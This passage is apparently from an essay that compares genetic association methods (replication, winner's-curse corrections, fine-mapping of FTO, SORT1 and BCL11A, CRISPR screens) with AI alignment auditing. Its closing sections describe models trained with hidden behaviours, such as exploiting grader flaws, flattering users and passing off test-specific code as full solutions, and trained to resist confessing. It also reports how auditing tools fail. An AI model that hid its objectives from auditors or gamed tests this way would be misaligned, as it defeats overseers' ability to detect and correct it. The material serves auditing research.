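| *UBLCP1* | 6.20 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 82% |
| *ANXA6* | 5.20 | 1.72 | 1.59 | 86% |
| *IL23R* | 5.13 | 1.35 | 1.13 | 41% |
| *IL13* | 4.53 | 1.37 | 1.27 | 76% |
| *TNFAIP3* | 4.34 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 70% |
| *STAT2* | 4.33 | 1.68 | 1.34 | 56% |
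| *TSC1* | 4.24 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 37% |
| *SMARCA4* | 4.23 | 1.37 | 1.09 | 27% |
| *IL1RN* | 3.29 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 40% |

All ten estimates shrank, and on average 61% of the effect remained. The variant near *HLA-B*, which was far above any threshold, barely changed. But z is only a rough guide to how much an estimate will shrink. *ANXA6* and *IL23R* had almost the same z in the scan, yet one kept twice as much of its effect as the other.

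Zhou and Wright point out that inflated estimates lead researchers to plan replication samples that are too small, and then to declare real variants "not replicated". Suppose a group sees a z-score of 5.9 and wants an 80% chance of passing the 0.05 level in new people. That takes an average z of 2.8, so a sample 23% as large as the first appears to be enough. But if studies the size of the first would average a z of only 4, the smaller sample has only about a 48% chance of confirming the real effect.

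### Expected and observed replications in 100 papers

If this kind of shrinkage is the main reason findings fail to replicate, the number of failures should be predictable. Palmer and Pe’er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability*, tried to predict it for traits measured on a scale, such as height. They found 332 papers with replication attempts in a public catalogue, 100 of which met the conditions for analysis. To avoid counting linked variants twice, they kept one variant per region, or locus, which left 1,652 loci.

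For each locus, Palmer and Pe’er calculated the replication sample's power to detect the first reported effect at the 0.05 level. These probabilities added up to 1,498 expected replications, or 91% of the loci, but only 793 (48%) replicated. They then corrected each effect for the winner's curse by finding the true effect that would, on average, produce the reported one given that paper's threshold. The expected number fell to 888. The winner's curse therefore explains 610 of the 705 missing replications, but the remaining gap of 95 was too large to be chance.

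They traced this gap to two features of the papers. In 13 papers, the variants were discovered in people from one continent and tested for replication in people from another. Another 48 gave a single sample size for the whole replication study, although the number of people with usable data differed from variant to variant. The other 39 papers had neither problem, and their results matched the prediction almost exactly. The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction. The stricter significance level is 0.05 divided by the number of loci that each paper tried to replicate.

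| Papers | Loci | Expected at 0.05, after correction | Observed at 0.05 | Expected at the stricter level, after correction | Observed at the stricter level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 | 1,652 | 888 | 793 | 610 | 519 |
| 39 with matched ancestry and a sample size for each variant | 707 | 458 | 457 | 316 | 304 |
| The other 61 | 945 | 430 | 336 | 294 | 215 |

The misreported sample sizes come from how large studies combine data. A consortium may have 10,000 people in its replication sample, but if some of its member groups never measured a particular variant, only 5,000 of them contribute to that result. If the average z is 3 with 10,000 people, the power is 85%. With 5,000, the average z is 2.1 and the power is 56%. Anyone who uses the larger number will expect too many replications. To check that this matters, Palmer and Pe'er used the maximum sample size for every variant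 in the 39 good papers, and the predictions no longer matched the results.

Ancestry matters because linkage disequilibrium differs between populations. A marker's average z is roughly the nearby causal variant's average z multiplied by the correlation between the two. If a causal variant has an average z of 8 in both samples, but its correlation with the marker is 0.9 in the first population and 0.3 in the second, the marker's average z falls from 7.2 to 2.4. In the 13 papers with mismatched ancestry, the shortfall was concentrated in the tenth of loci with the most power. Those loci should almost always replicate, so chance can't explain many failures among them.

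The working group pointed out that such a mismatch can be useful later in the search. Variants in *TCF7L2*, a gene linked to type 2 diabetes, did not show the same association in West Africa and East Asia as in Europe, and researchers used the difference to narrow the region where the causal variant could lie.

The near-perfect match of 457 to 458 is reassuring about the statistics of genome-wide scans, but it comes from only 39 of the 332 papers, or 12%. At least 58% of the 332 did not include the minimum data needed to check their claims of replication. Only four papers had mismatched ancestry and correct sample sizes, so Palmer and Pe’er could not say how much each problem contributed, and they acknowledge that both might be signs of some other weakness in the same papers. They also found that papers in high-impact journals tended to replicate more often than their power predicted, which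 suggests that journals select for successful replications.

The replications in the study were also all internal, meaning that the same team made each discovery, ran the second test and published both together. Palmer and Pe'er note that in other fields, independent teams have much lower success rates, and that external replication in genetics could also have a poor record despite their result. They excluded yes-or-no traits, which make up about two-thirds of the catalogue, but see no reason to expect a different result for them.

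### Correcting an estimate without new data

The best way to avoid the winner's curse is to estimate the effect from a new sample alone. Palmer and Pe'er point out that many researchers instead report a pooled estimate, which has more power for detection but keeps part of the bias. When there is no new sample, as is common in the largest biobanks, researchers can hold back part of their data or try to correct the estimate statistically. Holding data back reduces power, so statisticians have put a lot of effort into corrections.

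One widely used approach, conditional likelihood, finds the true value of μ that makes the observed z most probable, given that z passed the threshold. In practice this means solving the winner's curse formula for μ, as Palmer and Pe'er did. The estimate is very sensitive to small changes in z near the threshold. With c at 5.45, an observed z of 7.13 is corrected to 7.0 and a z of 5.90 to 4.0, but a z of 5.70 is corrected to 2.0. The difference of 0.2 between the last two halves the corrected effect, even though chance alone moves z by about 1 from sample to sample.

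Empirical Bayes methods use all the variants in the scan to correct each one. They rely on a result known as Tweedie's formula. If *p*(z) is the distribution of z across all variants, then the best estimate of μ for a variant with a given z is

estimate of μ = z + (slope of log *p* at z)

Where the distribution of z values falls steeply, variants with slightly smaller true effects greatly outnumber those with larger ones, so a high z is more likely to have been inflated by chance and the formula reduces it more. For example, if the z values across the genome followed a normal curve with a variance of 2, half of it noise, the formula would halve every z. The method doesn't depend on a significance threshold. It is weakest in the extreme tails, where the interesting variants are, because researchers have to estimate the slope from the data and there are few variants there.

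Resampling methods imitate a replication inside the original data. Zhou and Wright's projack divides the participants into five or ten groups, ranks the variants using all groups but one, and estimates the effects of the top-ranked variants in the group left out. It repeats this for each group and for many random divisions, then averages the results. In most of their simulations, this nearly eliminated the bias. In *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse in genetic association studies*, Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023) propose a faster version that needs only each variant's published estimate and standard error. It adds random noise to every estimate, ranks the variants again, and measures how far the new top-ranked values exceed the estimates they came from. It then smooths these differences over all the variants and subtracts the result from the original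 estimates.

Forde and colleagues compared the methods on data from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health records for about half a million people. For each of three traits (body mass index, height and type 2 diabetes), they split more than 330,000 people at random into two halves. One half served as the discovery sample, and the other provided unbiased estimates to check the corrections against. They then swapped the halves, which gave six comparisons. The table shows how much four of the methods changed the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, for variants that passed the significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. The percentages are calculated from their results, and a minus sign means the correction reduced the error. The last method adjusts each variant's p-value for multiple testing and converts the adjusted p-value back into an effect.

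| Method | Body mass index, first half | Body mass index, second half | Height, first half | Height, second half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional likelihood (most probable value) | +157% | +9% | +222% | +98% |
| Empirical Bayes (smoothed version) | −49% | −61% | −18% | −32% |
| Resampling from published estimates | −49% | −61% | −22% | −28% |
| Adjusted p-values | −40% | −62% | −19% | −28% |

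Conditional likelihood was worse than no correction in these four comparisons, mainly because it shrank borderline results too much. Two variants, which average over the possible values of μ, did better for body mass index in the second half but still made the height estimates worse. Huang, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Power, false discovery rate and Winner’s Curse in eQTL studies*, also report that methods of this type overcorrect, especially in small samples. The other three methods performed about equally well, and Forde and colleagues leave the choice between them to personal preference.

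Palmer and Pe'er predicted replication accurately with a method that estimates individual effects badly, probably because they were predicting a total. If the method shrinks some effects too much and others too little, the errors can cancel over 707 loci, whereas squared errors for individual variants only add up. Palmer and Pe'er describe their calculations for single loci as somewhat unreliable.

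For diabetes, only 31 variants passed the threshold in the first half of the data, and because of linkage disequilibrium they represented two independent signals. By chance, most of the variants had larger effects in the other half, so all the corrections made the estimates worse. Forde and colleagues suggest that a study needs at least 30 independent signals before it can rely on the better methods. A group with only two or three findings has to collect new data.

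### False leads that replicate

If an error affects every sample in the same way, neither a new sample nor a statistical correction removes it. Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis (2009), in *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, warn that false associations may replicate consistently if many studies share a bias.

Differences in ancestry between cases and controls are a common source of such bias. Suppose that 40% of people in the north of a country carry a harmless variant, compared with 20% in the south. A disease is more common in the north because of the diet there, so 70% of the cases in a study are northerners, but only 50% of the controls are. Then 34% of the cases and 30% of the controls carry the variant, which gives an odds ratio of 1.20. Later studies that recruit people in the same way will also find 1.20. The estimate doesn't shrink, because chance didn't produce it, and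 larger samples make the result more significant. Researchers have to remove the bias by design, for instance by comparing relatives or measuring ancestry and adjusting for it.

A variant that is only linked to the causal one is harder to rule out, because its association is real. Several studies replicated associations between breast cancer and four neighbouring variants in the gene *FGFR2*. All four meet the working group's criteria, but a single causal variant, possibly one that nobody had tested, could produce all four results. Picking the strongest signal in a region often identifies the causal variant, but not always. Huang and colleagues simulated variants that change how active a gene is, so they knew which one was causal. When power was at least 80%, the causal variant had the strongest signal 90% of the time, but substantially less often when it was very common.

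The working group considered conclusive replication only the first step in the search for a cause. The sequencing and laboratory work that follows is slow and expensive, so the group advised researchers to do little of it until the association had replicated.

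## Laboratory evidence: from an associated region to the gene that acts

A replicated association does not show which variant in the region is the cause, which gene it acts on, or in which kind of cell. The gene is hard to identify because few causal variants change a protein. Morris, Caragine and colleagues, in *Discovery of target genes and pathways at GWAS loci*, analysed 44 scans of blood traits and found that over 90% of the likely causal variants were noncoding, or outside the DNA that encodes proteins. A noncoding variant can still affect a trait if it lies in an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that raises a gene's activity. That gene may be more than a million DNA letters away, with other genes in between.

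### Fine-mapping

Fine-mapping uses the association statistics of all the variants in a region to estimate how likely each one is to be causal. In the simplest version, researchers assume that the region has exactly one causal variant, that they have measured it, and that every variant was equally likely to be the cause beforehand. In a large study, the odds that variant A is the cause rather than variant B are then approximately

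odds = exp((z_A² − z_B²) / 2)

In an invented example, a region has four linked variants with z values of 8.0, 7.8, 7.5 and 7.0. The top variant is 4.9 times as likely to be causal as the next one, and 1,800 times as likely as the last. Their probabilities of being causal are about 81%, 17%, 2% and 0.05%. Researchers usually report a 95% credible set, which they build by adding variants in order of probability until the total reaches 95%. Here the set contains the top two variants. If the study had twice as many people, the differences between the squared z values would double on average, and the top variant would reach 96% and be the only one in the set.

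A larger sample can't distinguish two variants that always occur together, because their z values are identical. A population with different linkage disequilibrium may separate them, as it did for *TCF7L2*. A region can also have several causal variants, and the software that Morris and colleagues used allows for up to ten. For a typical blood trait in UK Biobank, they found 469 independent signals and 3,328 plausible variants, or about seven per signal. A list this short can be tested in the laboratory, but it doesn't show which gene the variants affect.

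### FTO and obesity

In 2007 geneticists found that variants in a gene now called *FTO* were associated with obesity. No other common variants have a stronger link with body weight. According to *IRX3 controls a SUMOylation-dependent differentiation switch in adipocyte precursor cells*, people with two copies of the risk version have 1.7 times the odds of obesity, and carry about 3 kg more fat, compared with people who have none.

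Fine-mapping made little progress. In *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans*, Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues (2015) count 89 common variants in the region, spread over about 47,000 letters of DNA. Europeans nearly always inherit these variants together. None of them changes a protein. They all lie in introns, the parts of a gene that the cell cuts out before it makes the protein.

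Researchers found no difference in *FTO* activity between people with and without the risk variants, as *The importance of considering regulatory domains in genome-wide analyses* recounts. Mouse experiments had seemed to support the natural guess that the variants alter the gene's activity. *Obesity genetics in mouse and human* reports that mice without *FTO* are shorter and have less fat, while mice with extra copies eat more and get fatter. But those experiments changed the gene itself, which the variants might not do. They show that *FTO* can affect body weight, but they don't show that it explains the association found near it.

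In 2014 another team looked at how the DNA folds, because an enhancer has to touch the gene it controls. In human, mouse and zebrafish cells, the obesity region touched the start of both *FTO* and *IRX3*, a gene about 500,000 letters away. In samples of human brain, the variants were associated with differences in the activity of *IRX3* but not *FTO*. Mice without *Irx3* weighed 25 to 30% less than normal, mostly because they had less fat.

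To find the relevant cell type, Claussnitzer and colleagues then compared maps of active DNA in 127 kinds of cell. The region contained an unusually long enhancer in preadipocytes, the cells that develop into fat cells. The risk version of this enhancer was 2.4 times as active as the other version. To find the gene, they measured the activity of every gene in the surrounding 2.5 million letters of DNA, using preadipocytes from 20 people with two risk copies and 18 with none. Only *IRX3* and its neighbour *IRX5* differed in activity between the two groups. To find the variant, they looked for one that disrupts a DNA sequence that evolution has conserved. The best candidate was rs1421085, where the risk version has a C instead of a T. ARID5B, a protein that suppresses the enhancer, binds only the T version.

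The team tested the resulting hypothesis by changing one thing at a time. The table lists the main interventions on both genes. The first three rows come from earlier mouse studies, and the others from Claussnitzer and colleagues. Heat production matters because a fat cell that burns energy as heat stores less of it.

| What researchers changed | In what | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed *Fto* | Mice | Shorter bodies, less fat and less lean tissue; many died around birth |
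| Added extra *Fto* | Mice | Ate more and gained fat |
| Removed *Irx3* | Mice | Body weight fell by 25–30% |
| Blocked *Irx3* mainly in fat tissue | Mice | Fat as a share of body weight fell by 57%, with no change in appetite |
| Lowered *IRX3* or *IRX5* | Preadipocytes from people with the risk version | Heat production rose sevenfold |
| Raised *IRX3* or *IRX5* | Preadipocytes from people without it | Heat production fell by a factor of eight |
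| Changed one letter, C to T | Preadipocytes from a person with the risk version | *IRX3* and *IRX5* fell to normal levels; heat production rose sevenfold |
| Changed the letter T to C, then back | Preadipocytes from a person without it | *IRX3* and *IRX5* doubled, then returned to normal |

Only the experiments in the last two rows test the variant itself. They separate the effect of rs1421085 from that of the 88 variants that normally accompany it, which no study of a European sample could do. The reversal is also good evidence, because editing the letter back would not undo damage from the editing procedure. The C-to-T edit worked only when ARID5B was present, as the hypothesis predicts.

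The evidence is weaker on whether this mechanism explains human obesity. The edited cells came from very few people, and the experiments measured their heat production in a dish. The link to body weight depends on mice in which the researchers blocked *Irx3*, a much bigger change than the doubling the human variant causes.

A later paper, *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes*, reports that *IRX3* pushes fat cells towards burning energy, the opposite of what Claussnitzer and colleagues found. *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles* supports Claussnitzer and colleagues' finding, since heat-producing fat cells with the risk version had a lower capacity to make heat. Researchers also disagree about which tissue matters most. The 2014 team got lean mice by blocking *Irx3* only in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain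 that controls appetite. Claussnitzer and colleagues found that this reduced the share of fat by 19%, compared with 57% in their own mice, which suggests that fat tissue matters more but doesn't rule out a role for the brain.

Few geneticists now think that *FTO* explains most of the association, but it may contribute. The region touches the start of the gene, and *FTO* affects weight in mice. The lack of an observed difference in *FTO* activity is weaker evidence against the gene than it looks, because the effect on *IRX3* was also easy to miss. That effect appears only in preadipocytes, briefly, early in their development, and Claussnitzer and colleagues could not see it in whole fat tissue. A similarly brief effect on *FTO* in an untested cell type would also have gone unnoticed.

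### A cholesterol gene and a sickle-cell treatment

Genome-wide scans linked a region on chromosome 1 to heart attacks and to LDL cholesterol, which clogs arteries. The region contains three genes, *SORT1*, *CELSR2* and *PSRC1*. *SuRFing the genomics wave* reports that fine-mapping in about 20,000 Europeans narrowed the search to 22 variants, with the six strongest in a stretch of 6,100 DNA letters. In 2010 a team used data from people of African ancestry to narrow the region further, then tested pieces of it in human liver cells. One variant, rs12740374, creates a binding site for a protein that switches genes on. *Mapping Novel Pathways in Cardiovascular Disease Using eQTL Data* reports that in 62 liver samples, people with two copies of the rarer version had over 12 times as much *SORT1* activity as people with none. Fat samples showed no such difference.

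The rarer version goes with more *SORT1* and lower cholesterol, so raising *SORT1* should lower cholesterol. The team confirmed this in mice, where increasing the gene's activity in the liver lowered cholesterol and suppressing it raised cholesterol. But the same year, *Sort1, encoded by the cardiovascular risk locus 1p13.3* (2010) found that mice without the gene release fewer cholesterol-carrying particles from the liver, which suggests that less *SORT1* lowers cholesterol.

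Mitok, Schueler and colleagues explain in *Missense variants in SORT1 are associated with LDL-C in an Amish population* (2023) that conflicts like this made researchers doubt that *SORT1* was the right gene at all. The team looked for a different kind of evidence and found variants that change the SORT1 protein itself and are associated with differences in LDL cholesterol. That association is hard to attribute to the neighbouring genes. The case for *SORT1* is therefore strong, but the direction of its effect was still in question thirteen years after the mechanism was published.

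Follow-up work on *BCL11A* led to a treatment for sickle-cell disease. People with the disease have a faulty adult form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Before birth, everyone makes a different form, fetal haemoglobin, and patients who keep making some of it as adults have milder symptoms. *Genomic approaches to identifying targets for treating β hemoglobinopathies* describes the first scan for genes that affect this, which needed only 179 people, chosen from the top and bottom 5% of a group of healthy twins ranked by how many of their red cells contained fetal haemoglobin. The scan pointed to *BCL11A*, and larger studies in Sardinians, African Americans, Chinese and Thais soon replicated the result. Such a small scan could succeed because the effects are unusually large. Variants in three regions account for up to half of the inherited variation in fetal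 haemoglobin, according to *The Journey of Gene Therapy in Sickle Cell Disease*.

Biologists would not have picked *BCL11A* for a candidate-gene study. They knew it for its role in immune cells and brain development, as *The genetics of human hematopoiesis and its disruption in disease* notes. *Human fetal hemoglobin expression is regulated by the developmental stage-specific repressor BCL11A* (2008) showed that the gene is less active in people with the version linked to high fetal haemoglobin. To test whether this lower activity was the cause, the researchers reduced it in adult red-cell precursors, and fetal haemoglobin rose. Inactivating the gene in mice with sickle-cell disease reversed the disease's effects.

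A drug that disabled *BCL11A* throughout the body would be dangerous, because harmful mutations in the gene cause disorders of brain development. In 2013 researchers found that the variants from the association scans lie in an enhancer that *BCL11A* needs in red-cell precursors but not in certain immune cells. Doctors could therefore take bone marrow cells from a patient, cut this enhancer and return the cells. AZoLifeSciences' *STING-seq Discovers Causal Variants and Genetic Mechanisms for Blood Cell Traits* (2023) reports that dozens of trial patients had received edited cells and begun to make fetal haemoglobin. Britain and the United States approved the therapy, sold as Casgevy, at the end of 2023, sixteen years after the first scan.

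### Hundreds of interventions in one dish

Sixteen years for one region is too slow when scans have found thousands of them. Pooled CRISPR screens speed up the middle of the process by intervening on many regions at once. In CRISPR, a short piece of RNA, called the guide, leads a protein to a matching stretch of DNA. The protein cuts the DNA in gene editing, but for these screens researchers often use a version that cannot cut and attach other proteins to it that silence the DNA nearby.

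The researchers make guides for all the regions they want to test and use a virus to deliver them to a dish of cells, so that each cell receives a random selection. They then measure, in each cell, which guides are present and how active each gene is. To test one region, they compare the cells that received its guides with those that did not. Because the assignment is random, the comparison works like a randomized trial, and the same cells can be used for hundreds of these trials. *High‐Content CRISPR Screening*, a 2026 review, traces the method to two papers from December 2016.

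Morris and colleagues used this method on 539 regions from 254 loci, most of them chosen because a plausible causal variant overlapped a likely enhancer. They worked in K562 cells, a laboratory line that resembles the precursors of red blood cells. They recovered 46,583 cells with a median of 13 guides each, so a typical region was silenced in 978 cells. With one guide per cell, the same coverage would have taken about 527,000 cells.

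They then tested each region against the genes within 500,000 letters, at a false discovery rate of 5%. Silencing changed the activity of at least one nearby gene for 134 of the 539 regions, or 25%. These regions came from 91 loci and affected 124 genes. Eighteen affected more than one gene, so the screen found at least 152 region-gene links, of which about eight are probably false at that rate. Guides that matched no human DNA had no effect. The team also silenced 41 likely causal variants that did not overlap a known enhancer, and only one affected a gene, so the method seldom produces a signal where there is no enhancer to silence.

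In most cases the target was the gene nearest to the variant, but for 18 genes it was not. *FTO* therefore seems unusual, at least among blood traits. The 500,000-letter limit could exclude distant targets such as *IRX5*, but doubling it made little difference.

The screen could also distinguish between neighbouring variants. Near the gene *PTPRC*, the team silenced nine regions, each containing a plausible variant, and six of them affected the gene. In two of the other three regions, the variants were almost perfectly linked to variants in the six, which probably explains their associations. At another locus, silencing the region around the variant with the strongest association had no effect, but silencing the region around a weaker candidate reduced the activity of *MAPKAPK2* by about 36%.

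Two regions near *GFI1B*, a gene that controls other genes, provide a check on cause and effect. Silencing one region lowered *GFI1B* much more than silencing the other. The stronger intervention changed the activity of 1,161 genes across the genome, and the weaker one changed the same genes in a similar pattern but by smaller amounts, as expected if *GFI1B* drives the changes. The two interventions used different guides, so accidental damage elsewhere in the genome is unlikely to explain the matching results.

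### Following up the screen

Results from a pooled screen need individual tests, because silencing affects up to about 1,000 letters around the guide's target. It can therefore show that a region matters without showing that the variant does. Morris and colleagues followed up 46 variants with an editor that changes a single C to a T, and detected an effect on the expected gene for only three. They attribute the low yield to frequent editing failures, the small effect of changing a single letter, and gaps in the data from individual cells. Given these limits, the experiment does not rule out the other 43 variants.

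In one of the three successes, silencing the region around rs142122062 lowered the activity of *APPBP2* by about 27%, while inserting the T version of the variant raised it by about 67%. The screen had found the right gene, but without the extra insertion step, a researcher might have wrongly assumed that the variant lowers the gene's activity.

Sometimes the follow-up has to intervene on a gene rather than a region. Silencing one region reduced *CD52* by two-thirds and also slightly reduced *ZNF593*. The drop in *CD52* might have caused the drop in *ZNF593*, so the team silenced *CD52* directly. *ZNF593* did not change, which suggests that the region controls each gene separately.

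Even a confirmed target gene may not explain the original association, because the screen measured gene activity in a cell line, while the scans measured blood counts in people. Morris and colleagues state that finding a target gene does not prove that the gene causes the association, or rule out other genes that the region might control in other cells. They recommend further screens that measure how the cells themselves change.

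### How an intervention can mislead

The most common problem is testing the wrong cells. The *SORT1* variant has a large effect in liver and none in fat, and the obesity variant affects *IRX3* only in preadipocytes. A negative result in K562 cells is therefore weak evidence about a variant linked to white blood cells. Researchers would like to run pooled screens in cells taken directly from people, and *Mapping the functional impact of non-coding regulatory elements in primary T cells* describes one in immune cells. But getting many guides into each of these cells is harder than in a laboratory line.

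Redundancy among enhancers can also hide an effect. *Technological Convergence* reports that in large clusters of enhancers, only a few matter much on their own, but silencing several weak ones together can change the gene's activity. A screen that tests one region at a time would classify each weak enhancer as inactive. Morris and colleagues found no target for 405 of their 539 regions, and some of these are likely false negatives for this reason.

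Backups can even appear in response to the experiment. Geneticists can disable a gene permanently by altering its DNA (a knockout), or leave the DNA intact and reduce the amount of product the gene makes (a knockdown). The effects of the two often differ, though they should be similar. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) reports such a difference for *egfl7*, a gene active in zebrafish blood vessels. Knockdown caused severe vessel defects, but most fish with a knockout looked normal.

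Knockdown molecules can be toxic or hit other genes by mistake (an off-target effect), so many biologists would have blamed them for the damage. Rossi and colleagues tested this by giving the knockdown molecule to fish that already lacked a working *egfl7*. If the molecule were toxic, it should have harmed them too. These fish had few or no defects, so the damage in normal fish came from the loss of *egfl7*. The knockout fish had survived by making more Emilins, related proteins that can do a similar job. This response, called genetic compensation, did not occur in the knockdown fish.

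The same control can support the opposite conclusion. In fruit flies, knockdown of a gene called *pkm* stopped development, while flies without the gene developed normally. *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster* describes repeating the knockdown in flies that lacked *pkm* and concludes that off-target effects may have caused the original result. Without the control, the results in fish and flies look alike, although *egfl7* matters for development and *pkm* apparently does not.

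How often compensation happens is uncertain. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) lists cases in yeast, plants, fish, mice and human cells where a knockdown does more harm than a knockout. For most of the cases in its table, nobody had identified the compensating gene, so off-target effects could explain some of them. In the best-supported examples, defects appear where compensation is absent. Mice, for instance, have three Cyclin D genes, which help cells to divide. When researchers removed two, most tissues increased the activity of the third and developed normally. Only tissues that did not increase it had defects, and these were minor.

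A knockout with no visible effect is poor evidence that a gene does nothing, because related genes may compensate for its loss. Researchers can test for this by measuring whether those genes have become more active, by removing several of them together, or by comparing the knockout with a knockdown. Similar checks matter for AI models, whose internal components can also compensate for one another.

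### Genetic support and drug success

Drug trials are an independent test of this work, because a drug intervenes on a gene's product in people. *Mapping the functional impact of non-coding regulatory elements in primary T cells* cites several analyses that suggest drugs are at least twice as likely to succeed in clinical trials if human genetic evidence links their target to the disease. This is encouraging, because most drug failures happen after the target has shown promise in cells and animals.

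But the comparison mixes different kinds of evidence, from rare mutations with obvious effects to common variants near a gene, so we can't tell from it how much the laboratory follow-up adds to the scan. Companies may also choose genetically supported targets for diseases that are easier to treat. A doubled success rate can still be low. If one in ten drugs succeeded without genetic support, one in five would succeed with it.

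Genetic support for a target also doesn't establish whether a drug should raise or reduce its activity. For *BCL11A*, the association and the experiments in cells and mice all indicated that less activity would help patients. A company that wanted to lower cholesterol through *SORT1* would have good evidence that the gene matters, but conflicting evidence about which way to change its activity.

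## Controlled tests: audits of models with planted behaviours

In a blind auditing game, researchers train a model to have a particular hidden behaviour and give it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. If the auditors find nothing, the researchers know they missed it and can look for where the evidence was lost. By including some harmless models, the researchers can also measure false alarms. Geneticists can check whether a variant they found is real, but they can't count the ones they missed, because nobody has a complete list of the variants that cause a disease.

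Sheshadri and colleagues report that in the first such game, in 2025, three of four human teams detected the model's planted objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that had graded it during training. Anthropic has since reused the game to compare auditing methods. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the audited model as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. To win, an auditor has to find the single motivation behind these habits, not just list them, much as a geneticist has to find which of a group of linked variants is causal.

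Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Teams also differ in skill, and there are too few expert auditors to produce good statistics. Investigator agents avoid these problems because researchers can start them from the same state as often as they like.

### Pooling many investigations

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), one such agent won the game 13% of the time. It could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data, but it often fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, the success rate rose to 42%.

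If each run succeeds 13% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is 1 − 0.87ⁿ, or 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. The outer loop still has to pick out the right answer, and it does worse than the formula if it overlooks a correct finding or if the runs all make the same mistake. A pool of ten agents that succeeded 42% of the time would be losing almost half of the successes the formula predicts in one of these ways.

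Both figures may be too high for a new model, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game.

Anthropic built two more agents for other parts of an audit. One is a broad screen that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The other writes and runs a test for a behaviour that a researcher describes, which is close to replication. In 88% of its runs, the test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

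### Fifty-six models and one small investigator

AuditBench lets researchers test the same tools on many models, whereas a single game shows how well an agent finds one objective in one model. Each of its 14 behaviours appears in four models, one for each combination of the two ways of planting it and the two kinds of training against confession. All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and are instructed to act as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

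To plant a behaviour by demonstration, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model on 3,000 conversations designed to elicit it and 3,000 ordinary ones. To plant it by description, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They then pressed the models to confess and rewrote the confessions to reveal nothing. The weaker training against confession used only the rewritten replies, while the stronger training also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

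The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), it had to name ten possible behaviours, and another language model judged whether any matched the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

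The best tools were "scaffolded", meaning a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time, ran them on the target and returned the results.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The target continues many pieces of plain text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
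| Scaffolded prefilling | The target continues many replies whose first words are already written | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | The investigator writes each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | The investigator reads summaries of 50 automated audit conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | The investigator sees normal replies and replies with an "honesty" direction added | 22.3% |

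The 58.0% depends heavily on how the models learned their behaviour. On models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger. Since the four groups of models are the same size, the average for models trained on demonstrations must be about 31%. The gap makes sense because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 is likely to produce more of them when given plain text to continue. In the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the stronger training against confession, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone and none added more than 2.1 percentage points. The auditor of a real model doesn't know whether it resembles this group or an easier one.

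Petri scored low mostly because its scenarios had limited coverage. Sheshadri and colleagues ran its first version three times on each of the 106 scenarios that came with it, and kept the 50 transcripts that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour. Most of those scenarios give the model a chance to commit sabotage, but few of the 14 planted behaviours relate to sabotage. A GWAS likewise can't find a causal variant if nothing on the chip is linked to it.

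Even so, in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, the investigator identified the model that gives in to users who are wrong, compared with 17 runs with chat alone. For the model that withholds information to protect animals, the count was lower with the summaries, at 37 compared with 60. Reading the summaries seems to have replaced other work, as investigators that read them questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of the investigators that read the summaries used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

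### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by asking a language model whether a tool's output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the investigator, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arose because investigators never used unscaffolded text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Investigators given the unscaffolded version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brought out, even though the information was equally available with both versions.

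Other tools produced false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misaligned behaviour they didn't have, and investigators put their effort into following up these admissions. As a result, they scored 11 percentage points lower than with chat alone on the group that was easiest to audit.

In other cases the investigator had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery. Another model, when given an impossible programming task, writes code that works only for the listed test cases and presents it as a full solution. One of its most active SAE features was for the input and output format of competitive programming problems. In response, the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never gave the model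 an impossible task.

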